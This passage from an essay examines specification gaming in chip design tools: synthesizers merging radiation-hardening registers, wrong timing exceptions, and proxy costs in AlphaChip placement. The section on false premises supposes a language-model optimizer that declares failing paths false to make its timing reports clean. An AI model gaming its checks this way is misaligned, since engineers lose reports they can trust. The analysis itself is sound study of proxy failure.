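The same rules can undo protection against attackers. One simple defence against fault attacks computes a result twice and raises an alarm if the answers differ. If the synthesizer merges the two copies, the alarm compares a signal with itself and can never go off, so the tool replaces it with a constant that means "no fault".

In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures something like the chip's power consumption and infers secret data from it. Masking defends against this by splitting each secret bit into random shares. With three shares, b = b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃, where ⊕ means exclusive or (1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1). No single share reveals anything about b, but all three together do, so the circuit must never combine them all without first mixing in fresh random bits.

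Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems*, show how synthesis can break this rule. Their example is a masked circuit for "a and b". One of its three output shares is

c₃ = a₃b₃ ⊕ (r₁₃ ⊕ a₁b₃) ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ (r₂₃ ⊕ a₂b₃) ⊕ a₃b₂

where r₁₃ and r₂₃ are random bits. The order of the operations makes no difference to the answer, so a synthesizer may collect the three terms that contain a₃:

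a₃b₁ ⊕ a₃b₂ ⊕ a₃b₃ = a₃(b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃) = a₃b

This saves two AND gates. But now the circuit computes b itself before any random bit comes in, and its power consumption can reveal the secret. Knechtel and colleagues say an ordinary tool could easily make this choice, for instance to improve timing, but they did not observe a particular tool doing so. They add that a masked circuit can leak even when the synthesizer preserves the order, because the random bits may arrive late.

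How well a countermeasure works depends on the netlist it is added to, even when the countermeasure stays intact. In *ASCENT*, Bhandari, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) synthesized many versions of an AES circuit and added the same defence to each. The versions with the best area and delay were not the most resistant to power analysis. One reason is that synthesis determines which cells the circuit uses, and different cells consume power differently.

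### Is this specification gaming?

On one view, the tool worked correctly, because it was required only to preserve the function that the RTL describes, and it did. NASA points out that VHDL can cover logical states but not physical ones, so code with three identical registers never required three physical ones. The tool also cannot distinguish deliberate copies from careless ones, which designers want it to remove. On this view, the fault lies with an engineer who relied on something the language does not express.

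On the other view, the result should be judged by the designer's purpose. The designer wanted a circuit that would survive radiation and described three registers and a voter, but the synthesis tool produced one register and a wire. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming.

For triple redundancy, the second view is more convincing. The example has all the parts of a gaming case: a score (area), a purpose separate from the score (surviving radiation), and a design that scores well because it lacks the protection. Unlike with the mistyped clock period, the optimization itself caused the harm. A synthesizer that translated the RTL line by line, without optimizing, would have kept all three registers.

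The lock is a weaker example of gaming. Saving two literals created the path from 11 to unlocked, but the designer hadn't specified any behaviour for 11, and a tool that picked the state after 11 at random might have created the same path. The attack on the AES controller isn't an example of gaming, because the weakness was in the codes that people had assigned.

If merging registers is specification gaming, it is an ordinary kind that engineers expect and write guidelines against. It also isn't evidence that the tool has a goal about the world, because the merging rule contains nothing about radiation and the tool would merge the same registers in a chip for a household appliance.

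Still, stronger optimization makes this problem worse. A synthesizer that compares registers only within one module will miss copies in different modules, so the protection will survive by luck. A tool that analyses the whole design may find those copies.

### Remedies that depend on the designer

The most obvious remedy is to specify everything. MITRE's public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses includes state machines with undefined states. Backslash Security's *Improper Finite State Machines (FSMs) in Hardware Logic* recommends defining every state, catching unused ones with default statements and making the system default to a secure state. For the lock, this would mean adding a line that sends any unused state to idle.

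But that line may have no effect. The usual default in VHDL is an "others" clause, which NASA warns refers only to states the designer has named. The lock's designer names idle, check and unlocked, so "others" has no states left to cover. It doesn't cover the code 11, which exists only in the hardware.

A second problem can arise even when the designer specifies what should happen in state 11. The tool may determine that the machine can never reach that state and discard the instruction, because it makes no difference unless a fault occurs. *Creating Safe State Machines* (2012), from the design software vendor Mentor, explains that synthesis tools generally optimize away all unreachable states. A glitch can then send the circuit into a state from which it never recovers.

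Some synthesizers offer an option that generates "safe" state machines, with recovery logic for the unused codes. NASA advises engineers to examine the results carefully, because the option has sometimes produced too many gates. In other cases it added resets on the opposite edge of the clock, which left little time to release them.

Preservation directives are more direct. Most synthesis tools accept an attribute, such as "keep", "preserve" or "don't touch", that stops them from removing or merging a marked register or wire. This works well for three registers and a voter, but in a large design someone has to mark every object that matters, and the tool won't warn them about one they forgot. A directive, like a timing exception that makes the tool ignore a path, records a person's judgement, which the tool doesn't check.

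A designer can also have the tool create the redundancy. Microchip's *SYNTHESIS_ENABLE_TMR* setting, which is off by default, directs synthesis to use triple redundancy for registers throughout the design. The copies are then part of the required output, so the tool does not remove them as redundant. The setting covers only registers, whereas Habinc's method also covers the logic between them. Alternatively, the designer can triplicate the netlist after most of the optimization has finished, when it is easier to stop the tools from removing the copies.

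Someone still has to check that the protection is there. Berg and LaBel (2016), in *Verification of Triple Modular Redundancy Insertion for Reliable and Trusted Systems*, write that no available technique could confirm this completely and reliably, and propose their own method. ECSS, the European space standards body, includes a section on validating that a protective technique is well implemented and effective in its *Engineering techniques for radiation effects mitigation in ASICs and FPGAs handbook* (2023). For critical circuits, NASA recommends reading the synthesizer's reports very carefully and looking for unwanted copies of registers and for states that a state machine can't leave.

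Part of this search can be automated for don't-cares. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) presents a program that looks for don't-care transitions in both RTL and netlists, starting by exploring the states the circuit can reach. It does not need a trusted copy of the circuit for comparison. The program is meant to detect sabotage, since an attacker can hide a malicious function behind a transition that the specification doesn't mention.

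### Putting faults and attackers into the specification

These measures all protect particular objects. A more general remedy is to make security one of the optimizer's objectives, so that it can trade security against area as it does speed. According to Bhandari and colleagues, commercial synthesis tools cannot directly optimize for resistance to power analysis. Their system, ASCENT, searches for the sequence of ABC commands that produces the netlist hardest to attack. Its best result was 3.11 times as resistant as the ordinary optimized version, and the extra area never exceeded 6.61%.

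Measuring resistance properly takes too long to do for thousands of candidates, so ASCENT trains a model to predict it and searches for netlists with high predicted resistance. The prediction is a new proxy, and a netlist might score well only because the model is wrong about it. ASCENT guards against this by adding the countermeasure to the chosen netlist and then evaluating the finished circuit.

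Nahiyan and colleagues turn the requirement into a constraint. The designer lists the protected states and the states that may lead to them, and a small added circuit checks every transition against the list. If a transition would take the machine into a protected state from any other state, including an unused code, the circuit sends it to the reset state instead. The check takes one extra clock cycle and less than 1.5% of the design's area. They laid out the checking circuit by hand to give all its paths nearly equal delays, because a synthesis tool could have made the delays unequal and the attack possible again.

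Any such requirement needs a fault model, which states the faults the circuit must withstand. The wrong model can leave a protected circuit open to attack. Designers of space electronics typically assume that radiation causes single, random errors. Error-detecting codes suit that assumption because a few random flips almost always produce an invalid code. But an attacker who speeds up the clock can change several chosen bits at once and produce a valid code. When Nahiyan and colleagues added a standard error-detecting code to their five controllers, four remained vulnerable.

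Their own model includes clock, voltage and laser attacks but leaves out focused ion beams, which can set a single register without disturbing its neighbours. They reason that an attacker with that equipment would simply read the secret off the chip.

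## Timing constraints that are wrong

A synthesizer merges redundant registers when engineers haven't specified that the copies matter. False information can also lead a tool to produce a bad chip. Timing tools are especially vulnerable to this because engineers specify which parts of the circuit the tools may ignore, as well as the clock speed.

### Arrival times and deadlines

Static timing analysis calculates how late each signal in a circuit can arrive, without simulating any inputs. It starts at the registers and moves forward through the gates. If a gate's inputs arrive at 0.40 and 0.55 nanoseconds and the gate takes 0.10, the analysis adds 0.10 to the later arrival, so the output arrives at 0.65. Slack is the required time minus the arrival time. The required time is the clock period minus the register's setup time, which is how long before the clock tick its data must arrive. One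 pass over the circuit covers every path, which makes the method fast enough to run inside an optimizer.

Part of this speed comes from ignoring what the gates compute. Suppose a path runs through two AND gates, and the other input is v at the first gate and v′ at the second. A signal passes the first gate only when v is 1 and the second only when v is 0, so it can't pass both. The analysis times the path anyway and may report a violation. An engineer can remove the path from the analysis by declaring it a false path.

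A multicycle path does carry signals, but the design allows them several clock periods. Semiconductor Engineering's *Early Simulation Of Multi-Cycle Paths And False Paths* gives the example of a multiplier that takes two periods, with an enable signal that stops the result register from loading too early. Engineers call false-path and multicycle declarations timing exceptions. They also exempt paths between unrelated clocks. AMD's *Specifying Timing Exceptions* explains that no safe timing check is possible for these paths.

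Telang, Sharma and colleagues point out in *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification* that timing analysis has no mechanism for checking its own constraints. Leaving a constraint out can be just as misleading as getting it wrong, because the tool does not analyse unconstrained paths. Intel's *AN 584* (2021) warns that the report may then show no violations.

### A path with the wrong deadline

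With a clock period of 1.00 nanosecond and a setup time of 0.05, data must arrive by 0.95. A path that takes 0.90 has a slack of 0.05. If an engineer declares it a two-cycle path, the deadline moves to 1.95, and the tool can swap in smaller, slower cells until the path takes 1.90. If the receiving register actually loads at every tick, the data misses its real deadline by 0.95 nanoseconds.

| Stage | Path delay (ns) | Reported slack (ns) | Real slack if the declaration is wrong (ns) |
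|---|---|---|---|
| Before the declaration | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the declaration | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| After optimization | 1.90 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

The middle row is the important one because the declaration there is already wrong, but a chip built from that design would still work. The design fails only after the optimizer has used the extra time.

Forgetting to declare an exception does much less harm than declaring a wrong one, which can produce a chip that passes every check but doesn't work. When an exception is missing, as SemiWiki, a chip industry site, explains, the tool optimizes the circuit to meet a deadline that doesn't matter, which may waste some area.

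### How optimizers spend slack

*Slack Redistribution for Graceful Degradation Under Voltage Overscaling* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues) describes the standard approach, in which the tool uses larger cells and buffers to fix paths that are too slow (negative slack), and trades spare time on other paths (positive slack) for lower area and power. Many paths therefore end up just inside the limit, in what the paper calls a "wall of slack". *BlueShift* (Greskamp, Wan and colleagues) describes how the many paths in the wall quickly fail when such a chip runs slightly too fast.

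Kahng and colleagues laid out ten modules of an open-source processor, the OpenSPARC T1, at target clock speeds of 0.8 and 1.2 gigahertz. The faster versions took up 20.3% more area on average. A clock speed mistakenly set too low would therefore make the design noticeably smaller.

They also lowered the supply voltage, which slows every gate, and used simulation to count the clock cycles with timing errors. One control module reached an error rate of 2% at 0.91 volts, not far below the normal 1.00. But three modules stayed below 2% down to 0.5 volts, because their signals seldom switched. A path can be much too slow and still cause few errors, which makes a wrong exception hard to find by testing.

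The optimizer is also likely to slow down paths whose deadlines are wrong because of a wrong exception. A path with 1.05 nanoseconds of apparent slack offers far more savings than one with 0.05.

Thin margins make errors in delay estimates more serious too. Early in the flow, the tool has to estimate the delay of wires it hasn't drawn yet. Global routing plans the rough course of each wire, and detailed routing then draws it exactly. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency* (2023) reports that timing estimates from these two steps sometimes differ considerably, and that the estimates from global routing can lead the optimizer to resize or buffer the wrong cells.

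*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents 30 circuit design tasks in which the starting design missed its timing target. The agents could test their changes only with a timing analysis done before layout. Designs that passed this analysis often failed after layout, and one common mistake was to accept a design that barely passed. The agent that ranked first before layout was not the best after layout. The best agent after layout, which used GPT-5.4, met the target on 53.3% of the tasks.

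Kahng and colleagues got a similar result with an optimizer they wrote to move slack to the busiest paths. Its predicted power savings averaged 17.4% over the ten modules, but layout and simulation showed only 11.0%. They attribute the difference mainly to inaccurate estimates of the error rate.

A later analysis with the real wires can catch a bad delay estimate but not a wrong timing exception, because every analysis from synthesis to sign-off uses the same declaration.

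### Wrong exceptions in products

Some documented errors came from the chip vendor. The FPGA maker Altera supplied a queue for passing data between two clocks. The writing side counts the words it has written and sends the count to the reading side in Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step, so a reader that samples the count during a change gets either the old number or the new one. Altera's *Why do I see incorrect functionality in hardware for my DCFIFO* reports that the queue's built-in constraints wrongly declared the wires carrying this count a false path.

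With two bits, the Gray code for 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 00, 01, 11 and 10. Suppose the wire for the low bit is more than a clock period slower than the wire for the high bit. As the count goes from 00 through 01 to 11, the reader can see the high bit change first and read 10, which stands for three words. The writer has written only two, so the reader may fetch a word that isn't there. The false path constraint did not require the layout tools to keep the two delays similar. Altera calls hardware failures "extremely unlikely" but says they become more likely in fuller and faster designs. Its corrected constraints limit the difference in delay to 0.8 of a clock period.

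Another Altera block, for a radio interface, came with a file that declared paths false if they led to a register whose name ended in "sync" or "s0", among other patterns. Altera's *Why are all nodes ending with *sync*/*s0* incorrectly set to set_false_path* explains that the patterns matched names anywhere in the customer's project. A customer who named an unrelated register "frame_sync" would have lost the timing check on it. A third file, for a data link called Interlaken, removed the timing checks between all clocks. This did no harm in the example designs, but Altera warned that a customer's own design might not work in hardware if it used the same file.

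These notices describe errors that could make chips fail, but don't report particular chips that did. Telang and colleagues, engineers at Samsung and Cadence, tried a new checking method on several projects to see whether it would detect timing problems that had already occurred in manufactured chips. The method found missing clock definitions and a pair of related clocks that someone had marked as unrelated, which switches off the timing checks between them. The engineers don't say what each error did to the chip.

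### Errors where clocks meet

When data crosses between unrelated clocks, the receiving register may sample a signal just as it changes. Its output can then hover between 0 and 1 for a while, a condition called metastability. The usual protection is a synchronizer, often two registers in a row, which gives the first one time to settle. If S is this settling time, the standard estimate of the mean time between failures is

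e^(S/τ) / (W · f_c · f_d)

where τ measures how slowly the register settles, W is the width of the vulnerable moment around each tick, and f_c and f_d are the rates of the clock and the data.

Beer, Ginosar and colleagues (2013), in *MTBF Estimation in Coherent Clock Domains*, investigated a commercial 40-nanometre chip that failed at random far too often. The formula for the failure rate assumes that data changes are equally likely at any point in the clock period, but both of this chip's clocks came from a common source. With clocks of 125 and 150 megahertz, for example, a change can fall at only five points in the period, apart from small random shifts. If one of these points coincides with the vulnerable moment, failures are much more frequent than the formula predicts. The team located the fault from the chip's infrared emissions and told the user which frequency ratios to use. Using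 those ratios made failures about a hundred times rarer.

An experienced designer can make this kind of mistake with parts that have worked for years. *The Tale of the Silicon Re-Spin and the Bug That Got Away* (tomacadence, 2011) describes a designer who built a 64-bit queue from two proven 32-bit ones. The same read or write signal could reach one queue before a clock tick and the other after it. The two halves of the data then got out of sync, typically after a couple of hours, and the bug contributed to a decision to manufacture the chip again.

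The optimizer didn't cause either of these failures, but it can cause others. Siemens' *No One Expects Gate Level CDC Verification and Glitch Detection* describes a chip for safety-critical uses that kept hanging, even though timing analysis and checks of clock crossings in the RTL had found no problems. Engineers found three sources of glitches, or brief false pulses, among millions of signals. They fixed them, and the next version worked. A glitch between registers on the same clock does no harm if it ends well before the tick, but a register on another clock may sample it. A synthesizer can rearrange logic into a form that produces glitches, because the logic still settles on the correct value. Tech Design Forum's *Technology trends demand netlist-level CDC verification* adds that tools that insert logic for testing or power saving can also disrupt synchronizers. These cases resemble the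 merged registers more than the wrong exceptions, since the missing requirement was that the signal stay free of glitches.

Public reports probably understate how often clock crossings fail. According to SemiWiki, companies are reluctant to publicize these failures, which are also hard to reproduce. If ten thousand times as many units are sold as were tested for 30 days, and each runs for ten years, their total operating time is about 1.2 million times that of the test, so a fault that never appears in the laboratory can still appear many times in the field.

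### Proving that an exception is true

A program can check whether a path is false by writing down the conditions for a signal to get through and using a solver to test whether they can all hold. In an example from *TimingCamouflage+* (2020), v and v′ would both have to be true, which is impossible. If the conditions can all hold, the solver returns an input that satisfies them. Otherwise, the result proves that no signal gets through, as *EvoPath* (2026) explains. The answer depends on what counts as getting through, because some signals pass only for certain combinations of gate delays.

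For a two-cycle path, the program tries to prove that whenever the starting register changes, either the change can't reach the end register in that cycle or the end register doesn't change at the next tick. Vineeth B, Sachan and Jain applied this check at Intel to a chip with about 20,000 multicycle declarations (*Shift-Left on Timing Constraints Verification*). The program proved 66.17% of them and failed to prove 12.40%. Most of the rest had no valid path to check.

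An exception can be correct even when the program fails to prove it, so the program turned each failure into assertions, which are conditions that a simulator can monitor. The engineers reduced the number of assertions from 508,999 to 130,491 by giving the program more information about the design, such as which signals never change in normal use. But each piece of added information is another assumption that could be false.

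They then simulated the 4,588 assertions that concerned normal operation rather than test circuitry. Of these, 1,385 passed and 154 failed. The failures revealed seven wrong declarations, which the engineers corrected. The simulation never exercised the other 3,049 assertions, about two thirds, so people had to decide whether to add tests for them or accept them unchecked. The method didn't yet cover false paths.

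Ordinary RTL simulation also misses paths that are too slow, because it has no gate delays and the data still arrives on time. Telang and colleagues therefore add the delay artificially. If an engineer has allowed a path three cycles but the end register changes after one, their simulator holds the data back for two more and checks whether the design still works. On a supposedly false path, it inserts an unknown value and checks whether that value reaches the end register. Both checks work only if some test uses the path.

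Language models now write constraints too, and many of their errors produce no warning. *SDCoder* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 140 constraint-writing tasks. GPT-6.1-sol produced 129 scripts that loaded without errors or warnings, but only 94 of them set the right constraints. A smaller model the researchers trained for this job produced 128 scripts that loaded, and 126 of them were right. The researchers could find the silent errors by comparing each script's effect with a correct reference, which an engineer working on a new chip doesn't have.

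### A false premise is not a loophole

A design flaw comes from a false premise, rather than a loophole, if the design would have been good had everything the engineer told the tool been true. The two-cycle path is a case of a false premise, because slow cells would be the right choice if the data really had two clock periods. The three merged registers are a case of a loophole, since every line of the RTL was true and the circuit still lost its protection against radiation.

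The optimizer contributes to the harm, since the path worked until the tool slowed it down. But the tool was saving area wherever the constraints allowed, as its users wanted, and didn't look for a false declaration or create one. A stronger optimizer would use up more of the false slack, so accurate constraints matter more as the tools improve, even if the tools never game anything.

This would change if the optimizer could edit the constraints. *LATCH* (2026), which uses language models to fix timing on FPGAs, describes changing the constraints as an ordinary way to reach a target speed. A system that could edit constraints and was rewarded for clean timing reports could remove any violation by declaring the path false, which would be specification gaming. People can do the same, and AMD warns designers not to add exceptions "to hide real timing problems". Wang and colleagues prevent this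 by holding the constraints fixed. Zou and colleagues can't, because their model's job is to write the constraints, so they penalize an unnecessary exception more heavily than a missing one.

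## Placement and the measures that stand in for chip quality

Even when the description of the circuit is correct, including its timing constraints, a placement tool can optimize for something other than what engineers want, because computing what they want takes too long. Engineers care about the finished chip's power, performance and area (PPA), and the exact figures exist only after routing and timing repair.

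A placer needs scores far more often than full runs from code to layout could supply them. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, updated 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran a program that arranges the 133 largest blocks of a small processor. Each of its 80 parallel searches tries about 48 million changes in eleven hours. VLSIDA's tiny circuit took 33 seconds to go from code to layout. If scoring each change took that long, a single search would last 50 years.

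*See it to Place it* (2026), which uses vision-language models to improve layouts, gives two further reasons for relying on a proxy. Final PPA also depends on later tools, so it doesn't measure placement alone. And many public test circuits lack the technology data needed to calculate timing and power.

### Wire length, density and congestion

The most common proxy is half-perimeter wire length (HPWL), which Held and colleagues call BB(N). For a net whose pins have coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ), it is

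HPWL = (max xᵢ − min xᵢ) + (max yᵢ − min yᵢ)

For two or three pins, HPWL equals the length of the shortest wiring that runs only horizontally and vertically. Four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 4 have an HPWL of 8, but connecting them takes at least 12 units of wire.

A more serious limitation is that an unweighted total treats all nets alike. Suppose one layout gives nets A and B a length of 5 each, and another gives them lengths of 1 and 8. The second has the lower total, 9 instead of 10, but the second chip will be slower if B is on the slowest path.

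Two other proxies, density and congestion, describe how crowded the layout is. The placer divides the chip into a grid. Density is the share of a grid cell's area that components fill. Congestion compares the number of wires that will probably have to cross a grid cell with the number of tracks available. If 25 wires need to cross a grid cell with 20 tracks, five have to go around it, and if the neighbouring grid cells are full too, the router may fail.

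### Annealing and analytical placement

Simulated annealing starts from some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise it, normally with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Cheng and colleagues start with T at 0.005, so a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of surviving. When T has fallen to 0.001, the chance is below 1%. The early tolerance lets the search escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve.

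According to *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), annealing dominated placement until the mid-1990s. For roughly the next ten years, the leading programs repeatedly split the circuit into closely connected groups. Analytical placers then overtook them on all the large public benchmarks. Annealing still does well on layouts with up to about 100,000 components but is slow on larger ones.

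An analytical placer replaces HPWL with a smooth function that closely approximates it, calculates which way to move each cell to reduce that function, and moves all the cells at once. RePlAce, developed at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats cells as electric charges, so that crowded cells push each other apart. This prevents the heap that Scheible describes.

### Layouts that are too tight to route

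A placer can push overlapping cells apart and still produce an unusable layout, because a tightly packed region may need more wires than it has tracks for. Basilisk's designers had this problem with OpenROAD's placer. Markov notes that engineers may have to redo a layout when the router can't complete it.

Developers responded by making placers account for congestion. FastPlace 3.0 included congestion control in 2007, and in 2015 a contest at the ISPD conference supplied test circuits for placement driven by detailed routing. A common method is to run a quick, rough routing, find the congested regions, and treat the cells there as larger than they are. The placer's density rule then spreads them out.

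Net weights let a placer account for timing. In the example with nets A and B, a weight of 2 on B changes the totals to 15 and 17, so the placer now chooses the faster layout. DREAMPlace is a version of the analytical method that runs on graphics processors, and its 4.0 release of 2022 adjusts these weights while it places the cells.

The overfull regions are a case of specification gaming. The tight packing that shortens the wires and improves the layout's score also makes the region hard to route. Engineers caught the problem easily because a router reports when it can't finish.

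### How AlphaChip places macros

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to place macros, large ready-made blocks such as memories. A chip may have a few hundred macros among millions of standard cells, and the positions of the macros limit every later step of the design.

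The program first groups the standard cells into clusters and lays a coarse grid over the chip. It then places the macros one at a time. At each step, the neural network receives a description of the circuit's connections, the macros already on the grid and the next macro, and selects a grid cell for the centre of that next macro.

The network gets its reward only at the end. After the last macro, a simple placer that models nets as springs positions the clusters, and the program computes the proxy cost:

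wire length + λ · density + γ · congestion

The reward is the negative of this cost. Cheng and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.5. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, a trained AlphaChip network reached

0.092 + 0.5 · 0.509 + 0.5 · 0.829 = 0.761

Wire length contributes only 12% of this total. Timing doesn't appear in it at all.

AlphaChip's network can train on other circuits before it starts on a new one, which Google calls pre-training. But it can only choose grid cells, and its reward depends only on the layout, so it has no more opportunity than a classical placer to optimize anything outside the circuit.

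### The dispute over "superhuman" layouts

The *Nature* paper said that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The paper gave chip metrics for five blocks of Google's AI processor, the TPU, and compared AlphaChip's layouts with those from human designers, simulated annealing and RePlAce.

Markov argues that these comparisons were too weak. The paper didn't describe the human designers' qualifications or effort, it reported no chip metrics for annealing, and it used RePlAce on clustered circuits, which RePlAce wasn't intended for. The TPU blocks are also secret, so nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment.

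In 2022 a group at Google that included Markov reported in a paper that a better annealing program beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper, and an internal committee judged that the experiments didn't support its conclusions. Cheng and colleagues' first assessment in 2023 also favoured annealing. That September, *Nature* attached a warning to the 2021 AlphaChip paper. It also retracted a commentary on it by Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the paper and since changed his assessment, as Retraction Watch reported in *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). A year later the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team, and Google released a pre-trained model.

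*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied to the critics, Cheng and colleagues, that they had done no pre-training, and compared this to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game. On Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6. The paper also argues that the critics used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early. It adds that their circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, whereas Google's used technology below 7 nanometres.

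The reply also gives evidence in AlphaChip's favour. In a 2020 study, engineers compared the final metrics of layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations.

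Cheng and colleagues repeated their study to address most of these objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes and twice the recommended number of training rounds. They kept 8 graphics processors because a follow-up paper from Google had recommended that number. They tested three processor designs, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, in three technologies, including an academic 7-nanometre process. A commercial tool then completed every layout through routing.

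The table shows their results for BlackParrot, the design with 220 macros, in 45-nanometre technology. Total negative slack adds up all the timing violations, so values closer to zero are better.

| Placement method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 |
| AlphaChip, untrained at the start | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 |
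| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 |

Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and on wire length in seven. AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires in eight. On BlackParrot in this technology, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and Cadence's placer used fewer than 3.

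One check suggests that Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip properly. On Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, their runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published reference run. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. However, they did not test the newer version of AlphaChip that Google now recommends, which positions the clusters with DREAMPlace, because they wanted to test the claims of the 2021 paper.

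The public evidence therefore doesn't support calling AlphaChip "superhuman". Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final metrics in five of the six larger cases. AlphaChip may still work well on TPU blocks, particularly if Google pre-trains it on earlier versions of the same blocks, a possibility Markov also raises. But only Google can test this. Patrick Madden, an academic critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

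The participants have interests of their own. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that his review didn't disclose his part in the unpublished Google paper. RePlAce comes from Cheng and Kahng's university. The AlphaChip team has founded a company, Ricursive, which investors have valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

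### How well the proxies predict the finished chip

Whether a low proxy cost means a good chip matters more to the question of gaming than who won. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre technology, all with proxy costs below 1.0, and completed each one. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of layouts, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. The correlation of proxy cost with wire length was 0.40, and with power 0.32. With total negative slack, a measure of timing, it was only 0.09, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had better timing in about 55% of pairs.

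Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this analysis for including only layouts with low proxy costs. The objection has some merit, because narrowing the range of scores weakens almost any correlation, and a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still reject terrible ones. But an optimizer spends most of its effort on layouts that are already good, so a proxy that can't rank them is a real handicap. Goldie and colleagues also argue that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated proxies, as when language models learn by predicting the next word.

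The link isn't always this weak. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the same circuit, the proxy costs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. In 31 of the 36 pairs of runs, the run with the lower proxy cost also had the better timing. Nine runs are a small sample, but they show that the figure of 0.09 isn't a fixed property of the proxy.

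The proxy is much less reliable for comparing layouts made by different methods. In all nine cases, the human expert's layout had a higher proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but better total negative slack. In seven of them, it also had shorter wires. The proxy probably gives too much weight to congestion. On the larger designs, the human layouts scored worse on congestion, but the router completed them about as well as AlphaChip's, so the extra congestion wasn't causing problems.

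Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of placers in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits, eight of them with macros, ranging from a camera interface with 332 cells to a processor with 859,382. The team ran six algorithms: simulated annealing, WireMask-EA (an evolutionary method), DREAMPlace, AutoDMP (an automatically tuned version of DREAMPlace), and two reinforcement learning methods, MaskPlace and ChiPFormer. OpenROAD then finished the layouts, and its own macro placer was the baseline.

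Many of these methods minimize macro wire length, which counts only the connections to macros and can be computed as soon as the macros are placed. It correlated weakly with the final wire length and with every PPA metric. HPWL after all the cells were placed predicted the final wire length very well, but neither measure predicted timing well. WireMask-EA had 35% less macro wire length than OpenROAD on average, but its final wire length was 10% greater.

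The most striking circuit is ariane133, a version of Ariane:

| Method | HPWL (millions) | Final wire length (millions) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 4.25 | 5.69 | −1,914 |
| DREAMPlace | 4.83 | 6.35 | −690 |
| OpenROAD | 5.26 | 6.83 | −597 |
| MaskPlace | 6.25 | 7.85 | −245 |

Seven methods were tested on this circuit, and in 18 of the 21 possible pairs, the method with lower HPWL had worse timing. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's result to timing repair, which inserted fewer buffers in its layout than in others. This saved area and power but left slow paths unrepaired. AutoDMP's slowest path also had more wire than OpenROAD's, although its total wire length was 17% lower.

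The pattern doesn't hold for every circuit. On ariane136, a closely related circuit, shorter wires went with worse timing in only 10 of 21 pairs, about what would be expected by chance. On dft48, AutoDMP had the shortest wires and the second-best timing. Some of the poor results may also have occurred because the academic placers could put macros too close together for OpenROAD's later steps.

Newer work has found the same gap. *PPAPlace* (2026) cites benchmarking in which HPWL had almost no correlation with timing after routing, and all six AI placers produced worse PPA than a conventional method that follows the design's hierarchy. It also compared scores from four stages of the flow on ten circuits and found that HPWL and timing estimates made before routing both predicted the ranking of the finished layouts poorly.

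### Whether harder optimization makes chips worse

A weak correlation shows a proxy gap, meaning that the score leaves out something that matters. To show gaming, someone would have to find that improving the score further makes the result worse, and that whatever improved the score caused the damage.

Cheng and colleagues' annealing program comes closest to a controlled test of harder optimization. Between their two studies, they strengthened the search by periodically copying the best layouts to all the parallel searches. The stronger version lowered the proxy cost in two of the three 45-nanometre designs, improved wire length and power in all three, and improved total negative slack in only one. Harder optimization therefore helped with the qualities that the proxy roughly tracks but did not reliably improve timing.

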